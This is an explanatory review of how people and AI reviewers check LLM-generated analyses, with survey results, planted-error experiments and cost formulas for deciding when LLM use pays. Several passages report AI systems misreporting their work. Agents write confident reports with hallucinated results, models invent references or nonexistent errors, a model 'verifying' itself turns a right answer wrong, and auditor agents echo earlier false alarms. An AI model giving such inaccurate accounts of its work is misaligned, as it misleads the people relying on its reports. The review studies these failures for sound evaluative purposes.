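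The AI's explanation could also mislead, because an expectation based on it is likely to contain the AI's mistake. When asked how many items customers had returned, the AI counted units instead of distinct products. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, found that the table matched, and approved it.

Gu and colleagues set out to describe how people check analyses, not to measure how many errors they catch, but their counts give a rough lower limit on misses. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 reviews, while 39 of the analyses contained an error, so they noticed nothing wrong in at least five flawed analyses. The number of misses could be higher because a participant's concern wasn't always about the real error. Participants also had better conditions than in most offices. A practice task had shown them that the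 AI could be wrong, they had a written description of each dataset, and they weren't rushed.

### Checks people report

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. The respondents were researchers who program, mostly at US universities. Each described one recent task and how they had judged the AI's output.

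Running the code was the most common check, mentioned in 52.8 percent of accounts. Inspecting the output was mentioned in 22.5 percent, reading the code in 19.4 percent, and automated tests in only 2.8 percent. About half of the accounts described a single check. Running the code was the only check mentioned in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, where it is a sensible way to find out whether an error message has gone away. It was also the only check mentioned in 26 of the 121 accounts of data handling, where code can produce wrong results without an error message.

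A few respondents used a low-effort form of re-derivation, running the code on a small invented dataset with an obvious answer. This would expose the faulty join in the order query. If one order worth 100 has two line items and another worth 50 has one, the average order value should be 75, but the query returns 83.33. The test works only if at least one order has more than one line item.

O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between respondents' self-rated confidence in judging the AI's output and the number or kind of checks they described. This rating was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). A colleague's confidence that an output is right is therefore weak evidence that they checked it thoroughly. However, the respondents' accounts were brief and may have left out some checks.

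Databox, which sells analytics software with its own AI, surveyed just over 100 business users in June 2026 for *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), and their answers suggest a different mix of checks. Sixty-nine percent often or always used generative AI for analysis they shared with leadership, boards or clients, while 39 percent fully trusted it for that work. The table compares the checks in the two surveys, as percentages of accounts or respondents.

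| Check | O'Brien and colleagues | Databox |
|---|---|---|
| Asked another AI | 0.4 | 37 |
| Used intuition or a rough mental check | 11.1 | 32 |
| Compared with a known or trusted result | 7.5 | 30 |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0 | 29 |
| Calculated by hand, or re-derived from source data | 1.2 | 23 |
| Asked for an explanation, or checked the AI's reasoning | 2.8 | 15 |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. The researchers described one task in their own words, while the business users ticked items on a list covering the previous 30 days. A list reminds people of things they did, but they may also tick things they feel they should have done. Even so, only 23 percent of the business users reported re-deriving a figure, and the 18 visualisation practitioners interviewed in 2025 rarely described anything similar.

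### When academics check and when they don't

Neither survey explains why people decide to check LLM output. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, asked 16 academics to think aloud for half an hour while using an LLM for a research task they had already planned. Most used GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. The tasks involved finding, understanding or summarising information, and the study excluded programming. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they were interested in checking.

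Participants often checked an answer when it conflicted with something they knew, used language that seemed unlike the source, or made a bold claim without a reference. They therefore checked less when they knew little about the topic, often accepting summaries of unfamiliar papers while selectively checking summaries of familiar ones.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, such as a paper or thesis. This saves effort, since much of what people look up never ends up in their writing. But by then the unchecked information has already influenced their thinking, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the time to check it "may never come". Six participants also noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without further checks. One saw that a summary had confused GPT-4 with GPT-4V, a version that can read images, and decided that it "kind of doesn't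 matter".

A successful check could also discourage further checking. A participant who had received inaccurate quotations in the past looked up one of four quotations in a paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. An exact text search would not have matched that quotation, but the participant accepted it and didn't check the other three.

Some checks failed because they depended on the LLM. One participant asked the LLM for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Others searched a paper for the LLM's words and found nothing, because the LLM had rephrased the original. A participant who didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic had more success recomputing its example in a programming environment, a check that didn't rely on the LLM.

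### Tests with known flaws

In a planted-error test, people or models review work containing errors the experimenter knows about. The experimenter can then count how many errors the reviewers miss, which is impossible with interviews or surveys. A related test uses flaws that an AI produced on its own.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television maker's sales. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model now well out of date, wrote the analyses, and each contained at least one flaw. Participants saw a plain-language account of the methods and results but not the code. Every task carried a note that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants earned $8, and the top three earned another $6.

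Participants caught no flaw consistently and missed some serious ones altogether. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it looked for ways to increase sales without considering any advertising budget larger than the company's previous maximum, and nobody objected. Participants were better at spotting errors in what the AI wrote than at spotting omissions. Most did not notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the season, although people in marketing know that seasons matter.

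In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu laid out the AI's methods as separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps caught the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternative methods for each step, which some participants found too technical. The improvement from five in ten to eight in nine is encouraging, but with so few people, a gap that large would appear by chance about 14 percent of the time. The clearer layout made little difference to how many people caught most other flaws.

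These results probably understate how many errors the same people could catch at work, where they might open the data or ask a colleague. The researchers also counted some debatable omissions as flaws. On the other hand, they paid a bonus for finding mistakes and put a warning beside every analysis, which few workplaces do.

A much larger experiment, which didn't involve AI output, found that people who can program also miss simple errors. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) added a test to the World Bank's recruitment of research staff. Candidates estimated how a teaching programme had affected pupils' language scores, using data in which 99 stood for a missing score. The data dictionary explained this code, but a candidate who overlooked it would treat the 99s as real scores.

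The true effect was about zero, but the researchers built the data so that ignoring the 99s made the programme look helpful in one state and harmful in the other. Each candidate analysed both states, in random order. Candidates had just read about six earlier programmes with positive effects, so a harmful effect was unexpected.

The main analysis covered 788 candidates who had shown that they could run a regression. Of those whose error gave the expected result first, 7.8 percent spotted the error on that question. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected result raised the detection rate by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of almost 20 percent.

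The evidence for that increase is borderline, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.05, and it relies partly on a comparison the researchers had not originally planned. The planned comparison alone gave an increase of 1.0 point with a p-value of 0.61. The idea is still plausible, since several analysts in the 2023 study found errors by noticing a number that surprised them.

If people do check unwelcome results more closely, the errors they miss will tend to favour what they expected, and random mistakes would become bias. In this experiment the effect would be small. Out of 100 errors in each direction, about 92 would survive when the result was expected and about 91 when it was unexpected. The larger problem is that more than nine in ten candidates missed the error at first in both cases, even though a file they had been given explained it.

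In its survey, Databox showed respondents an AI-generated business summary with three planted errors, along with the underlying data, and asked them to choose from a list of six possible problems, three of them false. Five percent found all three errors, 51 percent found exactly one and 25 percent found none. The remaining 19 percent must have found two, so respondents found about one of the three errors on average. Twenty-eight percent marked at least one false problem as real, and 14 percent rejected an average that was correct.

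Choosing from a list is easier than finding an error unaided, and someone who ticked one item at random would have picked a real error half the time, but respondents had little reason to try hard. With about 100 respondents, the 5 percent result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 2 to 11 percent. Databox also reports that people who re-derived figures at work caught nearly three times as many errors as people who asked another AI. Its summary doesn't give the numbers in each group, and people who re-derive figures may be more careful in general. Databox also benefits if readers conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsafe for analysis.

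None of these tests measures how many errors professional data analysts catch in an LLM's work. The marketing and sales professionals had no background in data science, the World Bank candidates were not checking AI output, and only 12 percent of Databox's respondents worked in product or data roles. A small controlled experiment with scientists comes closer. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into a paper their AI research system had written, then gave eight people an hour each to review it.

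Four reviewers received the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, but only one matched an inserted error, an average of 0.25 per person. The other four reviewers also had an AI auditor connected to the system's full work records, and they found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each. The auditor's help may not explain the whole 14-fold difference, because the second group also had more information, and some errors may have been impossible to confirm without the records. The groups were also small, and the researchers were testing their own system. Reports that didn't match an inserted error weren't necessarily wrong, because the paper may have contained other flaws.

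### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system can also review work by itself. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the altered papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 set to reason at length, caught 71 of the errors in a June test. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Combined, the systems caught 93. Newer models may do better, and Litvak made these errors hard to find because the models had caught almost all of those in an easier first version.

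All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Such a statement helps rule out selective reporting. The marketing professionals also tended to overlook missing elements, so adding an AI reviewer may not catch the omissions that people miss. A written list of what a report must contain might help, since a reviewer can then check for each item.

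Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, or about 51 comments and seven caught errors per paper. Some of the other comments may describe real weaknesses in the original papers, and some are probably wrong. Someone has to go through them all, and without a false-alarm rate it is hard to know how worthwhile that is. An AI model also matched the comments to the errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the matches.

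Other studies have found serious false alarms. For *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd insertions in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 50 percent of them when it read one paper at a time but only 2.8 percent when it read large batches. In the large batches it also reported insertions that did not exist but resembled the planted ones, such as a "telepathic squirrel". Giving a model one document at a time is an easy precaution, though Gemini still missed half the errors.

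A reviewer may also repeat what an earlier one concluded. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested chains of AI agents in which a final auditor judged whether the work contained a defect. In 7,996 error-free cases where no earlier agent had raised a concern, the auditor raised none. When an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor wrongly blamed an agent in 34.4 percent of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models, and stronger ones may judge more independently. An analyst who wants a fresh opinion should probably still leave earlier reviewers' comments out of the request.

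Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, gives an example from September. When asked for the average delivery time, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 2.6 days, counting from the day each parcel was shipped. Counting from the day of the order, as a customer would, the average was 6.09 days. Rosidi also gave the model its own answers back and told it to verify everything. One review corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion, and another changed a right answer to a wrong one. These single cases don't establish error rates, but they illustrate the risk of accepting a model's corrections without checking them.

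AI reviewers do much better with the full record of an analysis. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from their system's report, falsified 25 of them and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. They scored it with F1, which combines recall (the share of errors found) and precision (the share of flagged claims that are really wrong):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.965 with the system's organised work records and 0.268 with the report alone. The second score is very poor, since flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. That score means the model found fewer than about a third of the 25 false claims. The false claims were about what the system had done, so they could be checked against the records. This kind of check cannot show whether the analysis itself was sound.

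The full record can also reveal results that no analysis produced, which someone reading only the report might accept. In early runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely hallucinated results, while others recalled published findings without analysing the data.

### Why a second model may repeat the error

Among Databox's business users, the most common way to check an AI's output was to ask another AI. This helps less when both AIs make the same mistakes, just as rerunning one model helps less when it repeats its mistakes.

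Suppose two models each give a wrong figure 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so a figure they agree on is wrong in at most about 1 percent of cases. If instead, whenever one model is wrong, the other gives the same wrong figure 60 percent of the time and the right figure otherwise, they agree on the right figure in 86 percent of cases and on a wrong one in 6 percent. An agreed figure is then wrong 6.5 percent of the time. Comparing the two models reduces the risk of error from 10 percent to 6.5 percent, while the analyst might expect it to fall to 1 percent.

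Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they agreed substantially more often than that, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If that pattern still holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but checking one model's output with another will catch a smaller share of them.

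Voting among many models also misses errors that the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Numerical estimates can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If k forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of a single forecast's error, is

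√[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k]

Averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error by only 8 percent. If the correlation were 0.2, averaging would reduce it by about 32 percent.

The choice of second model matters because two models can make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives four examples of model pairs answering difficult science questions. Of the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1 percent to 46.5 percent across the pairs. Few analysts have such figures for the models they use, but choosing a model from a different developer is a reasonable start.

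Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where two models can easily pick the same wrong option. In a long calculation, two models that make separate slips are unlikely to reach the same wrong total, so exact agreement on a number helps rule out random slips. It is much less useful for ruling out a shared misunderstanding, such as both models joining the orders to their line items and returning 116.67.

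AI reviewers also share blind spots. All 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard missed the same seven of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing any given error would have been about 0.02 percent, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Pooling their comments still raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, while voting produced worse answers about Colombian law than the best model did. A vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give, and at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the legal questions. A pooled list of suspected errors keeps those that only a few systems found, but someone has to check each one against the source.

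## How tolerance for error and bias decides where LLMs are adopted

Checking a suspected error against its source takes time. Whether that check is worth making, and whether an LLM is worth using at all, depends on how often the LLM is wrong and how much damage an unnoticed error does.

### A cost comparison in minutes

An analyst can compare two ways of doing a task by expressing every cost in minutes of work. Using an LLM pays when

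G + V + p[dF + (1 − d)L] < M + mL

The left side is the expected cost of doing the task with the LLM, and the right side is the expected cost of doing it by hand. The values below are assumed for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Writing the prompt | 5 minutes |
| V | Checking the output | 15 minutes |
| p | Chance that the LLM's output is wrong | Unknown |
| d | Share of errors that the check catches | 60% |
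| F | Fixing an error after catching it | 30 minutes |
| L | Loss from an error nobody catches | Depends on the task |
| M | Doing the task by hand | 60 minutes |
| m | Chance of an uncaught error in manual work | 2% |

Suppose the task is a rough sketch of a chart, and an uncaught error would waste an hour (L = 60). The expected time, including time lost to errors, is 60 + 0.02 × 60 = 61.2 minutes by hand and 20 + 42p minutes with the LLM, so the LLM is faster as long as p is below about 98 percent. For a figure in a board paper, an uncaught error might waste 100 hours of work (L = 6,000). The expected time is then 180 minutes by hand and 20 + 2,418p minutes with the LLM, so the LLM is faster only if p is below about 6.6 percent.

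These limits are error tolerances, the highest rates of wrong outputs at which using an LLM still pays. The general formula is

p* = (M + mL − G − V) / (dF + (1 − d)L)

| Loss from an uncaught error (minutes) | Error tolerance |
|---|---|
| 60 | 98% |
| 600 | 20% |
| 6,000 | 6.6% |
| 60,000 | 5.2% |

When the loss is very large, an hour of work hardly matters, and the tolerance approaches m/(1 − d), or 0.02/0.4 = 5 percent. The LLM is then worth using only if it leaves no more uncaught errors than a person would. The tolerance therefore also depends on the manual error rate. If people got 5 percent of board figures wrong instead of 2 percent, the tolerance at a loss of 6,000 minutes would be 14 percent.

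The 98 percent tolerance for a sketch depends heavily on repair time. In this example, repairing the LLM's draft takes half as long as starting again, so even an LLM that is nearly always wrong is worth using. If the draft is so poor that the repair takes a full hour, the tolerance for the sketch falls to 69 percent, while the tolerance for the board figure hardly changes.

### How much checking is worthwhile

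Every error that a check catches saves the loss L but costs F to fix, so a check pays for itself when

V < pd(L − F)

A 15-minute check is worthwhile for the sketch only if the LLM is wrong more than 83 percent of the time, but for the board figure it is worthwhile if the LLM is wrong more than about once in 240 outputs. An analyst who glances at sketches and checks board figures carefully may therefore be using their time well.

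The tolerance also depends on how good the check is. Databox's respondents found about one in three planted errors. With a check that weak, the tolerance for the board figure drops from 6.6 to 4.0 percent, and with no check, as in a fully automated report, it drops to 2.9 percent. If the analyst can compare the figure with a ledger total in two minutes and catch 95 percent of errors, the tolerance rises to 53 percent. A fast, reliable check can therefore do more for adoption than a somewhat better model.

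Full re-derivation takes as long as doing the work by hand, so V becomes 60. The table assumes that re-derivation catches every error and that the LLM is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Method | Sketch (expected minutes) | Board figure (expected minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 61 | 180 |
| LLM with a 15-minute check | 24 | 262 |
| LLM with full re-derivation | 68 | 68 |

Re-deriving the figure eliminates the time saving, because the analyst now spends 68 minutes on a one-hour job. For the board figure, this option still has the lowest expected total time, including time lost to errors, but only because two calculations catch errors that one would miss. A colleague could do the second calculation instead, for a total of about 121 minutes, so the LLM is useful here as a faster way to get one. If both calculations share a mistake in 1 percent of cases, the board figure's expected total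 rises by 60 minutes.

Another way to make an LLM worth using is to lower p by giving it less to do. For deterministic tasks that run with little or no human supervision, Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) recommend in *Position* that companies use language models to extract structured information from text, and leave storage and calculation to databases and other software. They prove that such a system is wrong no more often than its extraction step if the rest of the system is sound. The proof compares the system with a model that can't consult the database, so it is weaker evidence for choosing the system over current agents, which can query a database and run code.

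### Why repeated bias lowers tolerance

Suppose an LLM estimates the average order value at each of a company's 100 branches, and each estimate is off by 5 euros. If the errors are randomly high or low, the average across branches will typically be off by 5/√100, or 0.50 euros, but if every estimate is too high, it will be off by the full 5 euros.

For many decisions, such as how much stock to order, small errors do little harm and large ones do disproportionately more. If the loss grows with the square of the error, an error ten times as large causes 100 times the loss. A loss of 60 minutes then becomes 6,000 minutes, and the tolerance falls from 98 to 6.6 percent.

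Bias is also harder to catch. An analyst who compares the branches will see nothing odd, because all the figures are too high by the same amount. If the share of errors caught falls from 60 to 30 percent, the tolerance falls again, to 3.8 percent. But a shared error may be easier to fix. If one saved script produced all 100 figures, correcting the script repairs them all.

### Other ways to calculate the cost

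Ramakrishnan, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, proposed a "generative AI cost equation" in *A Practical Guide to Gaining Value From LLMs* (MIT Sloan Management Review). A manager adds up the costs of using an LLM, adapting it to the accuracy the task needs, and detecting and fixing its errors, then compares the total with the cost of business as usual (*How to find the right business use cases for generative AI*, MIT Sloan). Romero (2026) writes the equation as an inequality in *Generative AI Cost Equation* but credits it to George Westerman, another MIT researcher.

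The adaptation term is a useful addition. If a team spends 600 minutes writing definitions and tests for a monthly report, that adds 50 minutes to each report in the first year, which is more than the 40 minutes the LLM saves when it makes no errors. Spread over five years, it adds only 10 minutes per report. However, the inequality has no separate term for mistakes in manual work or for LLM errors that nobody catches, although Ramakrishnan warns that uncaught errors can damage a company's reputation.

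Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, offers a formula based only on time:

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

Whether an LLM saves time on a task can be estimated with the fraction (W + I + C + E) / (P × H). W is the time to write a prompt, I is the wait for the reply, C is the time to check it, and E is the vendor's fee converted into time. P is the chance that a reply is good enough to use, and H is the time the task takes by hand. If the result is above 1, using the LLM wastes time. Glyph, a programmer, gives the example of a 45-minute task where each attempt takes five minutes of prompting, one of waiting and five of checking. The fraction is 0.49 if one in two attempts succeeds, 0.98 if one in four does and 1.22 if one in five does.

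Glyph's formula gives an error tolerance of 67 percent for the one-hour task with 20 minutes of prompting and checking. The result is the same for the sketch and the board figure because the formula assumes that the user catches every error and tries again. Glyph acknowledges that errors can slip through and do damage, but the formula doesn't account for that damage.

Glyph also argues that people misjudge how much time LLMs save, because they remember a prompt that saved four hours more readily than a ten-minute failure. A user may celebrate the four hours without noticing that the failed attempts before it took six. Glyph offers no measurements, but the argument is a good reason to time the work instead of estimating it afterwards.

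### How people decide in practice

If people make roughly this trade-off, they should check more when an error would matter more. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people between December 2024 and January 2025, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among the 187 who used LLMs, 38 percent said they always verified the output, 51 percent did so selectively and 11 percent never did.

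A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer based on the likely consequences of an error. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would have a greater impact, when their own knowledge helped less in judging the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical. These three conditions correspond roughly to L, d and p. The true share is probably higher, because the figure counts only people who brought this up in their own words.

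The 38 percent figure is probably too high, because some participants who said they always verified output also admitted relying uncritically on LLM summaries. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and asked about everyday use of ChatGPT, so analysts may behave differently.

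Some people also skip checks without weighing the risk of error. One participant thought ChatGPT was reputable, and another assumed its information came from valid sources. Both probably underestimated how likely it was to be wrong.

Some users do tolerate frequent errors where failures have minor consequences. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, interviewed 19 heavy users between April and July 2024. Some said that LLMs failed to give useful help at least half the time, but that this mattered little because they noticed quickly. Almost none of the 19 checked output systematically, though. One, who worked in cybersecurity, relied almost entirely on an LLM both to propose security checks and to validate them, a task where an uncaught error could be very expensive.

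*The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division between tasks, using surveys, interviews and user tests from 2023 and 2024 with people who prepare datasets at Google. Participants were reluctant to use LLMs where the output had to be deterministic or quantitative, or where they could not accept hallucination or bias. They used LLMs to produce "silver" datasets and had experts rigorously validate "super-golden" ones. The models are long out of date, but it still makes sense to match the amount of human checking to a dataset's purpose.

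In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared professions by interviewing 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Some were researchers who worked closely with practitioners. Participants were more comfortable using AI for low-stakes work such as administration.

Ease of checking also affected adoption. A participant in public health was happy to ask an AI tool for spreadsheet formulas, because they expected a wrong formula to fail when typed in. A formula that runs but returns the wrong result would pass that test, so people may think their checks catch more errors than they do.

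The same participant described a problem with bias. Asked for analogies to explain vaccines, a model suggested a soccer game for Latino and Hispanic communities and a bulletproof vest for Black communities. The model did better when the participant tried again more recently. Much of the harm from such a message would fall on the people who received it, so an analyst's time is a poor measure of that harm.

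Stakes alone don't explain who uses AI. Participants in journalism, law and the public sector described using it to search large collections of documents, while those in medicine said that doctors seldom did. A journalist who makes a mistake at the research stage may get only a mild reprimand, but a lawyer who misses a document can face serious legal consequences. Lawyers may use these tools anyway because searching by hand is so slow. Clients pay for the hours that lawyers spend reading, so the high cost of manual work can offset the potential harm from an error. This explanation is tentative because only two participants worked in law.

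### Trials with office software

The UK's Department for Business and Trade trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an LLM to Word, Excel and other office programs (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences for October to December 2024, about 70 percent of them to volunteers. It analysed diaries from 300 staff, who recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it.

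For data analysis, the diaries showed an average saving of 2.0 hours per task. The saving fell to 1.7 hours when the department counted time spent on unused Copilot output as a loss, and to 0.6 hours when it also counted time spent on tasks that staff had taken on only because they had Copilot. The cost comparison has no term for these extra tasks because it assumes that someone would otherwise have done the work by hand.

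The department also watched staff complete set tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
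| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, so based on those results it would not be worth using there, however little an error mattered. With the slides they were much faster but far less accurate, so whether Copilot was worth using would depend on how serious an error would be. But the sessions involved only six people with Copilot and five without, spread over four tasks, and the department points out that differences in skill could easily explain the results. The diaries cover far more tasks, but they rely on people's own estimates of the time they saved.

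The pilot was part of a larger trial, the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which gave licences to 20,000 employees in 12 organisations. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* puts adoption at 71 percent in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging program, and 23 percent in Excel. Caution about exact figures might explain the gap, but many civil servants may just use Excel less than Teams.

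The UK's Department for Work and Pensions published a more recent evaluation, covering 3,549 staff, in January 2026 (DWP, 2026). The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025, so it provides little evidence about newer models.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives estimated time savings for 156 work tasks. The average was 1.9 percent, and problem-solving and data analysis had one of the largest, at 11.8 percent. On a one-hour task, 11.8 percent is about seven minutes, far less than the 40 minutes assumed above. If seven minutes is the saving before any errors, the tolerance for error falls from 98 to 20 percent for a sketch and from 6.6 to 5.3 percent for a board figure. Tolerance for error in low-stakes work therefore depends heavily on how much time the LLM saves.

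Adoption remains partial in 2026. LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) reports on a Google study of how people use Gemini models. Even in occupations that had adopted AI, the median share of tasks involving it was 21 percent. This is consistent with people choosing which tasks to use AI for, but it doesn't show that accuracy was their reason.

### Distrust after seeing an error

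People don't always judge errors by their consequences. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Later research is mixed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. According to the literature review in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), attitudes depend on the context, and aversion to algorithms is often stronger among subject experts. People tend to expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and lose trust quickly after an error, even a minor one. This could help explain why experienced analysts are wary of LLMs, although much of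 the research predates LLMs.

Giving up on an LLM after one more error can also be reasonable. Suppose an analyst has used one for 20 board figures and found one error, a rate of 5 percent. An error on the next figure would raise the rate to 9.5 percent, above the tolerance of 6.6 percent. If the analyst had instead found ten errors in 200 figures, another would raise the rate only to 5.5 percent, and there would be little reason to stop. Giving up is aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' sense if the analyst would have forgiven a coworker with the same record.

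Lasting distrust doesn't seem to be the usual reaction to LLM errors. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49 percent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a slight loss and 31 percent a significant one. Some of those who reported a significant loss apparently lost trust during the survey, when they were shown an example of a hallucination.

Practitioners may be more willing to use LLMs if they can change the output. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes this to a greater sense of control. Editable code gives an analyst that control, but a finished chart alone does not. People can also keep distrusting LLMs after the model that caused the distrust has been replaced, so Ramakrishnan's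 advice to reassess rejected tasks periodically is sensible.

### Who bears the loss

The comparison assumes that one person bears the whole loss from an error. Suppose an uncaught error in a board figure loses the company 6,000 minutes but the analyst only 600. The analyst can then tolerate an LLM error rate of up to 20 percent, and the company up to 6.6 percent. If the LLM is wrong 10 percent of the time, using it cuts the analyst's expected time from 72 to 46 minutes but raises the company's from 180 to 262.

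*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically. A worker chooses how much to delegate to the AI and how hard to check its output, and the employer sees only the results. In one example, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. If the worker can't spot the AI's errors and the manual work takes 2 units of effort, then with the paper's default values the worker gains more by delegating without checking (3.1 units) than by doing the work (2.5 units). The employer, however, gets less when the worker delegates (4.9 units instead of 6.9).

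The worker in this example is neither careless nor mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in checking ability can switch a worker from careful checking to none, and that a better AI can leave the employer worse off because workers delegate more. These results are theoretical, and how often such effects occur in real offices is unknown.

The loss from an error can also fall more heavily on the individual than on the employer. Yu and colleagues' participants mentioned lawsuits, damaged reputations and the loss of a professional licence. One compared AI with doctors, who carry malpractice insurance, and objected to taking instructions from an algorithm unless someone else accepted the liability. A professional who bears these risks might reasonably refuse a tool even if it makes fewer errors than people do.

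Insurance could shift some of the loss. Some vendors promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but one of Yu and colleagues' participants noted that the lawyer remains responsible to the client. Three economists argue, according to MIT Sloan, that companies able to underwrite the risks of AI output will have a competitive advantage, because AI produces work faster than people can verify it. To set a price, an insurer would still need a good estimate of how often uncaught errors occur.

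Employers also influence the choice. Five of the 18 visualisation practitioners felt they had to use AI, which gave them another reason not to work by hand. At the Department for Business and Trade, by contrast, some staff used Copilot less if their colleagues or managers were hesitant about it.

Professional rules can restrict the use of LLMs regardless of how accurate they are. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality, for example, may prohibit entering a client's information into a chatbot without informed consent. Courts and California's state bar have begun to issue guidance on generative AI, though a participant in Yu and colleagues' study said that regulation was still catching up with use. The Department for Business and Trade has a disclaimer for work that involved AI. None of the staff it interviewed mentioned the disclaimer, but some added it during the observed tasks.

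Requiring more review can discourage LLM use mainly where errors do the least harm. Suppose a professional body required another 30 minutes of review for all AI-assisted work, and that this raised the share of errors caught from 60 to 80 percent. The tolerance for a board figure would rise from 6.6 to 10.6 percent, because catching more errors is worth the extra time. The tolerance for a sketch would fall from 98 to 31 percent.
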